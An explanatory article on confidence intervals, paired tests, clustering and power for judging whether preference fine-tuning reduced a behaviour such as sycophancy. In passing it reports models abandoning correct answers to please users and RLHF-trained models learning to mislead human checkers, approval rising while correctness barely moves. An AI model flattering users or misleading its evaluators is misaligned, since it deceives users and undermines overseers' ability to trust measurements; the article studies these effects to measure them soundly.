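# Did the fine-tuning work? Confidence intervals for before-and-after changes in model behaviour

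## What a before-and-after gain measures, and what else can produce one

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a chat assistant. The language model can already continue text and follow instructions, and its developer now adjusts it using comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two replies, and a label showing which reply a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first trains a model that can follow a user's questions, then collects preference data and uses it to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply, and finally trains the language model to write replies that score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of *Direct Preference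 Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

Developers often use this kind of training to reduce an unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy, which includes dropping a correct answer because the user objects to it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a DPO data set for reducing sycophancy, built from trivia questions. The user proposes a wrong answer and asks whether it is right; the preferred reply disagrees and gives the correct answer, and the rejected reply says yes. Each pair has a twin in which the user is right and the preferred reply agrees, since a model trained without the twins could learn to contradict every user.

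To find out whether the training worked, the developer needs a behavioural metric, which scores each reply, usually 1 for the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores over a set of prompts. The details of the scoring rule affect what the metric measures. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the metric is the share of multiple-choice exam answers that the model changes after the user tells it that the answer is incorrect. This includes cases where the model corrects a real mistake. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, count only questions that the model gets right on its own, and record how often it then moves away from the correct answer.

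One also cannot assume the direction of the change. The DPO stage of training made OLMo 3, an openly documented model, more sycophantic, although the data for that stage contained no apparent sycophantic signal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces such increases to the models that wrote the preferred and rejected replies. The higher the ratio of the first model's sycophancy to the second's, the more sycophantic the tuned model becomes.

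### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer uses DPO to train a model to keep its correct answers when users mistakenly object to them. The developer tests the model before training (the baseline) and after it (the tuned model) on the same 120 prompts containing such objections, collecting one reply per prompt from each. The baseline gives in on 48 prompts (40%) and the tuned model on 36 (30%). The gain, meaning the fall in the rate of the unwanted behaviour, is 10 percentage points.

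| | Tuned model gives in | Tuned model holds firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline gives in | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Baseline holds firm | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 36 | 84 | 120 |

Of the 36 prompts whose outcome changed, 24 improved and 12 got worse. The gain is the difference between those two numbers divided by 120.

Even a gain measured without error needs careful interpretation. Earlier studies cited by Yao and colleagues found that chat models dropped correct answers on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording of the objection, so the 40% figure is specific to this wording. Yao and colleagues also separate two things that a rate of changed answers combines: how hard the user's claim pushes the model, and how large a lead the correct answer had to begin with. The answer flips to the user's suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A tuned model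 may therefore give in less often because it has become surer of its answers in general, even though the user's claim pushes it as hard as before. Whether that counts as success depends on what the developer wanted. Yao and colleagues distinguish the two effects by comparing items on which the model was equally sure of its answer.

### Ten points without an improvement

Four things could produce the table above even if the fine-tuning had achieved nothing.

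Prompt noise is the error that comes from drawing these prompts rather than others like them. Across a very large pool of possible objections, the fine-tuning might make the model firmer on 15% and weaker on another 15%, perhaps because it now resists blunt contradiction but yields to polite doubt. The gain over the whole pool would then be zero. A sample of 120 should contain about 18 prompts of each kind, but it can easily contain more of one than the other. A sample with 24 prompts where the model became firmer and 12 where it became weaker would give exactly the developer's result.

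Reply noise can produce a gain without such a pool. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can give in to an objection on one attempt and resist the same objection on the next. Suppose the two models behave identically and 36 prompts happened to come out differently the second time. Each of those 36 was as likely to change for the better as for the worse, so at least 24 would change for the better about one time in thirty. A developer who tracks ten unrelated behaviours would have a better than one-in-four chance of seeing a split like that in at least one of them. The amount of reply noise also varies between tests. Lambert reports figures from the OLMo 3 team, who ran the same evaluations three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation of the scores was typically about 1.5 points on a set of hard science questions and about 0.2 on a broad exam benchmark.

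With only one reply per prompt, prompt noise can't be separated from reply noise. A prompt on which the tuned model always holds firm looks the same in the two-by-two table as one on which it held firm by chance.

Run noise is the difference between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, which set things like the order of the training data. Suppose the recipe leaves the rate at 40% on average, but individual runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 5 points. About one run in forty-four would land at 30% or lower. If the developer trains five models and keeps the best, the chance that it lands there is about one in nine. Keeping the best is ordinary practice. Lambert recommends trying several seeds on the most promising settings, and notes that a final model can benefit from a positive outlier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning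 for Greek, found that run noise was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. A model with a lucky seed really does give in less often, which benefits its users, but the improvement comes from the seed rather than the recipe.

The last possible source of a gain is scoring that makes different errors on the two models. For free text, a language model called a judge often decides whether a reply gave in. Suppose both models truly give in on 48 of the 120 prompts. On the baseline's replies, the judge catches 44 of the 48 and wrongly flags 4 others, for a total of 48. The tuned model has learned to write a paragraph of balanced discussion before giving in, and the judge now catches only 32. With the same 4 false alarms, the total is 36, and the gain is again 10 points.

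An LLM judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Those two models were unrelated, and a baseline and its tuned version should be more alike. But preference fine-tuning rewards the features that make a reply look good, and this can mislead human scorers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions under a three-minute limit, before and after RLHF. With a reward model trained on general chat preferences, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness barely moved, so the approval rate alone would have looked like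 a real improvement. With a reward model trained for the task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

Adding prompts reduces both prompt noise and reply noise, while adding replies to the same prompts reduces only reply noise. To reduce run noise, the developer has to train the model again. None of these steps reduces the judge's error. With 12,000 prompts instead of 120, the same judge would produce the same false 10-point gain with an interval a tenth as wide, so the extra data would make the wrong answer look better supported. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that some published improvements may come from judgment errors.

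### The statistical terms

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. In the running example it is about 5 points, so if the developer repeated the exercise with fresh prompts and replies, the measured gain would typically be about 5 points from the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from just above zero to just under 20 points. Charts often show one standard error on either side instead. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but that readers take it as nearly certain to do so.

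A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a supposition, usually that the true gain is zero, and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. In the coin-toss example, a split of 24 to 12 or worse, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.065, but the common large-sample approximation puts it slightly below 0.05. The conventional cut-off for "statistically significant" is 0.05, so whether the developer's result is significant depends on the choice of test, which is a good reason not to rely much on the label. A false positive is a test result that indicates a difference where none exists. If the true gain is zero and all the assumptions hold, a test with that cut-off gives a false positive about 5% of the time. Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that the test will detect a true gain of a stated size.

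The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of intervals that would contain the true value over many studies, which statisticians call coverage. A particular interval, such as 0 to 20 points, either contains the true gain or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common errors, including the belief that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside a particular interval. Experts make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 surveys of such misunderstandings. In one survey, only about 2% of 562 students and researchers rejected all six false statements about an interval.

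Arawjo considers the distinction pedantic for most practical decisions, and with large samples that seems fair. A more serious mistake is to forget that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct, a condition Greenland and colleagues stress throughout. One assumption is that nobody picked this metric for the report because it came out well. Another, in this setting, is that the judge makes the same errors on both models.

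### Three claims, three intervals

"The fine-tuning worked" can mean at least three things, and a developer should say which, because a different interval goes with each.

The narrowest claim is that this model is better on these prompts. This claim treats the prompts as fixed, so only the replies could have been different. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls the corresponding quantity benchmark accuracy. The usual interval is too wide for this claim because it also allows for the choice of prompts. A narrower interval requires several replies to each prompt, which the developer in the example does not have.

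More often the developer means that this model is better on prompts like these. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The interval from 0 to 20 points applies to this claim because it includes prompt noise as well as reply noise. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population, according to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work by Keller and colleagues. In practice, test prompts are rarely drawn at random. A developer who writes 120 objections in one afternoon has sampled one person's way of objecting, and blunter or gentler wording can change how often the same model gives in.

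The broadest claim is that this recipe makes models better. That claim includes models nobody has trained yet, so its interval has to reflect run noise, which can't be measured by adding prompts. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states that its intervals cover the finite test set for the models as trained, but not seed variation. It reports the result for each seed separately, and the effect had the same direction in all 15 combinations of model and seed. Even so, a few seeds give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) calculates that with three runs, the true standard deviation between seeds could plausibly be anything from about half to more than six times the measured one. The developer in the example has only one tuned model, and an interval for the recipe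 can't be calculated from a single run.

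## Deriving the interval: pairs, related prompts and sample size

The developer's interval of roughly 0 to 20 points comes from the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt, calculated as the baseline's score minus the tuned model's. The difference is +1 on the 24 prompts that improved, −1 on the 12 that got worse and 0 on the other 84, and its average is the 10-point gain.

The uncertainty of that average depends on the variance of the differences, which equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every changed prompt has a square of 1, so the average square is 36/120, or 0.30. Subtracting 0.1² leaves 0.29. If the prompts are independent draws, the variance of the average is 0.29 divided by 120, and the square root of that is the standard error, 4.9 points. With b prompts improved and c worsened out of n, the same steps give:

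SE = √( (b + c) − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With 1.96 standard errors on either side, the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 19.6 points.

Now suppose the developer had tested each model on its own set of 120 prompts and found the same two rates. A yes-or-no score with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the baseline and 0.21 for the tuned model. With separate prompts, these variances add, giving 0.45. The standard error is then 6.1 points and the interval runs from −2.0 to 22.0.

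The gap between 0.45 and 0.29 comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two models' scores rise and fall together across prompts:

variance of the difference = variance of baseline + variance of tuned model − 2 × covariance

If the two models' failures were unrelated, both would give in on about 12% of prompts (0.4 × 0.3). They actually both give in on 24 prompts, or 20%, so the covariance is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the two variances gives 0.45 − 0.16 = 0.29. Some objections are likely to make both models give in, and a sample with unusually many of them raises both rates. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels most of this shared error, but only if both models saw the same prompts. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" and recommends pairing wherever two models answer the same questions. Without pairing, the developer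 would need about 186 prompts per model to get the same precision.

Pairing helps more when fewer outcomes change. If the fine-tuning had improved 15 prompts and worsened 3, the rates would still be 40% and 30%, but the standard error would be 3.4 points and the interval would run from 3.3 to 16.7 points. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, one type of method changed the correctness of only 2.5% to 7.5% of answers. A 3.0-point gain from that type was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain, on the same number of questions, from a type that changed many more answers.

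A reader who knows only the two rates can't work out the paired interval. With 48 failures before and 36 after, the paired standard error could be anything from 2.7 points (12 prompts improved and none worsened) to 7.6 (48 improved and 36 worsened). *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reanalyses a published table of nine models' exam scores. The table had no question-level results, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, which found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A paired test might have found some of those three gaps significant. A developer can report b and c alongside the two rates in one line.

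### A published before-and-after comparison

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) used the paired formula on a fine-tuning experiment in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained seven models on reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, and used 100 multiple-choice questions in each of six other languages to compare each model before and after training. The training used correct answers instead of preferences, but the arithmetic is the same. Depending on the model, the paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

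DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 75 to 81 correct answers in Amharic. Six answers improved and none got worse, so the paired interval is 1.3 to 10.7 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have given about −5.5 to 17.5. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gained 7 points in Maltese, but 14 answers improved and 7 got worse, so its interval is −1.9 to 15.9. This gain is larger than DeepSeek's but is weaker evidence of improvement, because its interval includes zero.

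The study also includes a case where the formula fails. None of Qwen3-8B's 100 Hebrew answers changed between right and wrong, so the formula gives an interval of 0.0 to 0.0, which implies that the effect is known exactly. But if fine-tuning changed 2% of all such answers, a sample of 100 would still show no changes about 13% of the time. Intervals designed for small samples don't shrink to zero width in this case.

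Haj Ahmed and colleagues call their intervals "descriptive bookkeeping" and base their argument on the raw size of the gains, partly because readers often misinterpret confidence intervals. Relying on raw size makes little difference for their largest gains, of 30 points or more, but it matters a lot for the many gains of 1 to 3 points, where they do use the intervals to identify which gains they can't distinguish from zero.

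For DeepSeek-V3.1, the average gain across languages is 2.3 points with an interval of 0.8 to 3.8, which matches the formula with n = 600. But those 600 are 100 questions from the Belebele test, each in six languages. If training helped a model with a question in Hebrew, it may well have helped with the same question in Korean. In that case the interval is too narrow, but the counts for each language are not enough to work out by how much.

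### Related prompts

Safety tests often have the same structure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that their prompts tend to come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so they contain less information than the same number of independent prompts would. Statisticians call each group of related items a cluster.

Suppose that the developer's 120 prompts were 20 trivia questions, each with the user's objection in 6 paraphrases. Suppose also that the differences for one question have a correlation of 0.3. This intra-cluster correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Write v for the variance of one difference. The sum of six independent differences would have variance 6v. With correlation, every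 ordered pair adds a further 0.3v, and six items make 30 ordered pairs, so the variance is 6v + 9v = 15v. The ratio of 15 to 6 is the design effect, 2.5. For clusters of size m and correlation ρ, the general formula is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.5, from 4.9 to 7.8 points, and the interval becomes −5.2 to 25.2. The 120 prompts give about as much information as 48 independent ones. That effective number would be 20 if the correlation were 1, because the paraphrases would add nothing, and 120 if the correlation were 0, because no adjustment would be needed.

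The developer can also use a formula from Miller to calculate a clustered standard error directly from the differences, without the correlation. The developer subtracts the average gain from each prompt's difference, adds up the results within each question, squares those 20 totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by 120. The adjustment can be large. For single scores of Anthropic models, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times on a mathematics test with each question in many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

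For a before-and-after gain, though, the relevant correlation is between the differences, and using the correlation between replies gives the wrong interval. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, had four models answer 120 prompts five times each. Replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, for a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 replies were equivalent to about 407 independent ones for estimating an overall rate. *Who Gets Named* warns against using that design effect to compare the models with each other. Every model answered every prompt, so the effects of an unusual prompt largely cancel in the comparison, and the adjustment would widen an interval that pairing should narrow.

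Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated it that way for ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 exam questions, with the 14 subjects as clusters. The median correlation was only 0.001, but the formula multiplies the correlation by m − 1, and a subject has about 859 questions on average. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects, which gave a correlation of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5. That raised the required number to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. A developer whose gain comes mainly from one type of objection will likewise need more prompts than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

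Several replies to one prompt also form a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful replies on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, and only about half of the replies to one of the four prompts were harmful. Treating all 1,640 as independent would exaggerate the evidence. The simple remedy is to average the replies to each prompt, then apply the paired calculation to the averages, with n still equal to the number of prompts.

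### How large a gain the test can detect

A gain is significant at the usual cut-off when its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Estimates vary around the true gain, and 80% of them are no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true gain must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For the developer, this minimum detectable gain is 2.80 × 4.9, or 13.8 points.

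A true gain of 10 points is only 2.03 standard errors, so the test would find it about 53% of the time. Turning the calculation round gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power:

n = 2.80² × variance of the differences / gain²

With a variance of 0.29 and a gain of 0.10, n is about 227 prompts. Halving the gain to 0.05 quadruples n, to about 910.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval | Minimum detectable gain | Chance of detecting a true 10-point gain |
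|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 120 prompts for each model | 6.1 | −2.0 to 22.0 | 17.2 | 37% |
| The same 120 independent prompts | 4.9 | 0.4 to 19.6 | 13.8 | 53% |
| The same 120 prompts: 20 questions in 6 paraphrases | 7.8 | −5.2 to 25.2 | 21.8 | 25% |

To detect a 10-point gain using paraphrases, the developer would need about 570 prompts, or 95 questions with six wordings each. With only one wording per question, 227 questions would be enough.

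Ordinary sample-size calculators can mislead here. Most are built for unpaired comparisons, and a natural shortcut is to multiply their answer by 1 minus the correlation between the two models' scores. Kotawala shows that with three common tools this gives about half the required number, because they return a figure based on the variance of one model's score, while the difference involves the variances of both. For the running example the shortcut gives about 114 prompts, so a developer who used it would have thought that 120 were enough. (Kotawala also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but Miller derives it for a paired analysis and includes the covariance.)

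The harder part is choosing the inputs before seeing the result. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests estimating how often two models will agree from a development set or past comparisons, then repeating the calculation for a range of plausible gains. For metrics without a convenient formula, it recommends simulation, in which the researcher generates many artificial data sets with an assumed gain, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the test detects the gain. Using this approach, the paper found that several language benchmarks popular at the time were too small to reliably detect the improvements claimed on them. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection test with 1,725 examples, the minimum detectable improvement was about 1.6 points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points.

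They also warn against calculating power from the observed result. This mistake is easy to make in the running example because the observed gain and the assumed true gain both happen to be 10 points. A result right at the significance threshold always gives an "observed power" of about 50%, so it adds no information beyond the P value. The 53% is informative only if the developer had a separate reason to care about a 10-point gain, for instance because a smaller gain would not justify the training.

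Kotawala does compare the sample size with the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size, but uses the comparison to judge the test and concedes that, for a single pair of models, it adds no information to the P value. In one sobering example, two models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. The large-sample test gave P = 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, on either side of 0.05, much like the developer's results. The benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

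Extra replies can partly substitute for extra prompts. Miller's formula splits the variance into real differences between prompts and reply noise, then divides the reply noise by the number of replies per prompt. In a hypothetical test with 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More replies could not take it below about 6.6, because the variation between prompts remains.

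Miller advises against setting the model's sampling temperature to zero to remove reply noise, unless the developer wants to know about the model at that setting. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely next word. Suppose the chance of giving in varies evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, and each reply is a single word, yes or no. At temperature zero, the model then never gives in on prompts where that chance was below 50%, and always gives in where it was above 50%. The variance between prompts triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance with a single random reply per prompt, so the developer gains no precision, and averaging more replies can no longer help. The overall rate of giving in may also change. For single-word answers, a better option is to read the probability of each answer directly from the model, which removes reply noise without changing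 the behaviour.

### Why significant results from weak tests overstate the gain

Low power also exaggerates the gains that a test detects. With a standard error of 4.9 points, only an estimate above 9.6 points counts as significant. If the true gain were 5 points, the test would detect it about 17% of the time. Those significant estimates would all be at least 1.9 times the true gain, and they would average about 12 points.

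Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, and about 1.4 for a true gain of 10 points in the running example. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power drops below about 50%. Below about 10%, significant results also have the wrong sign fairly often.

Their main example is a published finding that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant results from a study of that size would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

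The exaggeration comes from selecting which results to report, for example by announcing only the behaviours that improved significantly or by dropping the training recipes that showed no effect. A 10-point result from this test that was selected in this way probably overstates the gain. If a developer reports every measured gain, significant or not, the estimates are right on average, however noisy they are.

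The amount of exaggeration depends on the true gain, which is unknown. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking a plausible value from outside the study, such as the results of similar experiments, but for a new fine-tuning method there may not be any. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since said these calculations are mainly of rhetorical value and that he would not use them in practice. They seem most useful before the test, as an argument for using more prompts. Afterwards, they give a reason to doubt a surprisingly large gain from a small test, but they depend too much on a guess about the true gain to correct the estimate.

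### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

All the standard errors above treat the prompts as a sample from a larger set. If the claim is only about these 120 prompts, the variation between prompts drops out of the formula, leaving only reply noise.

Treating the questions as fixed narrows the interval more when each question gets more replies. In Miller's hypothetical 198-question test, variation between replies accounts for three quarters of the variance when each question gets one reply, so the standard error for the fixed test would be 87% of the usual one. With ten replies per question, it would be 48%. Even on a fixed set of prompts, the gap changes from run to run when the model samples its words at random. Kotawala's argument that the gap is a fixed quantity and needs no test therefore holds only if the replies never vary.

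Keller and colleagues estimate accuracy on the wider population with a generalized linear mixed model instead of averaging the scores. The mixed model describes the chance of a correct answer in terms of the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, it gave similar accuracy estimates to averaging, with narrower intervals. However, it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

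A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the table task than in the argument task, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore favour more questions for the table task and more replies per question for the argument task.

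To estimate a before-and-after gain with the mixed model, the developer also has to let the effect of fine-tuning vary between prompts. A mixed model with a difficulty for each prompt but a single effect of fine-tuning implies that training made every prompt easier by the same amount. If the fine-tuned model now resists blunt objections but yields to polite ones, that is false, and the interval would be too narrow. Estimating the variation well takes several replies to each prompt.

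With 20 trivia questions in 6 paraphrases each, "prompts like these" could mean other trivia questions or just other phrasings of the same 20. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation within groups is not in itself a reason to adjust, but that having sampled the groups from a larger population is. So the developer should use the 7.8-point standard error for a claim about trivia questions in general, but would not need it for a claim about new paraphrases of these 20. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the subjects a benchmark covers. Treating the subjects as a sample supports conclusions about new subjects, whereas a test that treats the whole benchmark as fixed supports conclusions about that benchmark alone.

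The choice of clusters is a judgment, and results can depend on it. When Kotawala treated all MMLU-Pro questions as independent, the test was too small to separate 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs of models reliably. Clustering by subject raised that number to 6, splitting each subject in half gave 5, and clustering by difficulty gave all 9. The algebra is correct in each case, but it doesn't show which grouping matches how new prompts will differ from the old ones.

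Simulation can show whether 120 prompts are enough for the normal approximation, and running an unchanged model twice can show how much of the variation is reply noise. The assumption that the prompts resemble random draws from the conversations that matter is harder to check, because that requires evidence from outside the test set. If the developer wrote only blunt objections, the standard error would still be 4.9 points, even if the tuned model gave in to every polite objection.

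## Simulations: which intervals and tests hold up in small samples

The developer's interval of 0.4 to 19.6 points relies on the central limit theorem, by which the distribution of an average's errors approaches a bell-shaped normal curve as the sample grows. The theorem gives no minimum sample size, and whether 120 prompts are enough depends on the data. Researchers usually check this by simulation, because they know the true gain only in simulated data.

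A coverage simulation for the running example would start with a known true gain. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model firmer on 20% of a huge population of prompts and weaker on 10%, for a true gain of 10 points. A computer draws 120 prompts at random from that population, calculates a 95% interval and records whether the interval contains 10. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of intervals that contain 10 is the procedure's coverage. If coverage is 90%, the intervals are too narrow and miss the true gain twice as often as they should. If it is 99%, they are wider than necessary, and the developer will overlook gains that the data support.

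Coverage figures have chance error too. The standard error of a coverage near 95% is 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 repetitions and 1.3 with 300.

### Rare behaviours and intervals that collapse

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, began with the simplest case, the accuracy of a single model. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

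Coverage is much lower than that average near the ends of the range, where the interval can have zero width, as the paired interval did for the 100 Hebrew answers that never changed after fine-tuning. If a sample contains no failures, the estimated rate p is 0, and so is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true failure rate of 2% and 100 prompts, such samples alone bring coverage down to about 87%. Arawjo ran a similar simulation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), with 12 true rates, most of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%. The normal interval's coverage was 69% with 15 prompts, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100.

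Both studies recommend the Wilson interval instead. It calculates the standard error from each candidate for the true rate, not from the observed rate, and keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observation. With 0 failures in 100, a candidate rate p stays in the interval as long as

p² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/100

which holds up to p = 3.7%. In Arawjo's simulation, the Wilson interval's coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96.0% at every sample size from 15 to 100.

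For a safety claim, often only the upper limit matters. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 independent replies without a failure is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% at p = 3.0%, so 0 failures in 100 independent replies gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3.0%. When there are no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of replies. To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in 1,000 replies, a developer would need about 3,000 replies without a failure.

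Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior distribution for the true rate and updates it with the data. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, S failures in n replies give a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. This method did very well in their main simulation because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees an average coverage of 95%. Their appendix has a fairer test, with true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. In that test the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer than too narrow, and the problem shrank as the samples grew.

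However, separate intervals for the two models don't show whether the fine-tuning worked. The Wilson intervals, 31.7% to 48.9% for the baseline and 22.5% to 38.7% for the tuned model, overlap even though the paired interval for the gain excludes zero. Comparing the two separate intervals by eye loses the benefit of testing both models on the same prompts.

### Intervals for the gain

*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) found that the ordinary paired interval has poor coverage and can have limits outside the possible range. *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions* (Bonett and Price, 2012) proposed a simple correction that performed as well as the best available methods in its tests. The developer adds one imaginary prompt that improved and one that got worse, then uses the usual formula with b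 + 1, c + 1 and n + 2.

In the running example, this changes 24, 12 and 120 to 25, 13 and 122. The estimated gain becomes 12/122, or 9.8 points, with a standard error of 5.0 and an interval of 0.1 to 19.6. The adjustment makes almost no difference with this many changed prompts, but it matters a great deal for the unchanged Hebrew answers, where the Bonett–Price interval is −2.7 to 2.7 points.

Many developers would instead use the bootstrap, which needs no formula. A computer draws 120 prompts from the developer's own 120, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the gains forms the interval. Using synthetic and real data, Arawjo compared the bootstrap with about a dozen other methods, including Bonett–Price and a paired Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues. The synthetic data included many lopsided cases, such as one where the two models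 differed on 8% of prompts, always in the same direction. For the real data, Arawjo drew small random subsets from large benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the truth. The table shows average coverage for yes-or-no outcomes, where the target is 95%.

| Interval | Data | 15 prompts | 30 prompts | 50 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Synthetic | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
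| Bootstrap | Real benchmarks | 83.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Paired Bayesian | Synthetic | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Paired Bayesian | Real benchmarks | 97.1% | 96.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett–Price | Synthetic | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Bonett–Price | Real benchmarks | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

The bootstrap falls short because it can only repeat outcomes that are already in the sample. In the lopsided case above, 29% of 15-prompt samples contain no changed prompt. Every resample from one of these samples gives a gain of zero, so the interval shrinks to zero width, as the normal one does.

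This failure barely shows up in false positives, because an interval that has collapsed to zero is correct when the true gain is zero. Across the synthetic data, the bootstrap's overall coverage was only 78%, but its intervals excluded zero in just 2.3% of cases where the true gain was zero. A study that checked only for false positives would have missed the problem.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 prompts. This advice seems right for rare behaviours, and for any test with fewer than about 50 prompts. But on real benchmarks the bootstrap was close to its target with 80 prompts or more, and the developer's data, with 36 changed prompts, are very different from the lopsided cases. Kotawala found that with 500 prompts the bootstrap's false-positive rate was within 0.9 percentage points of 5%, and recommends the bootstrap for graded scores.

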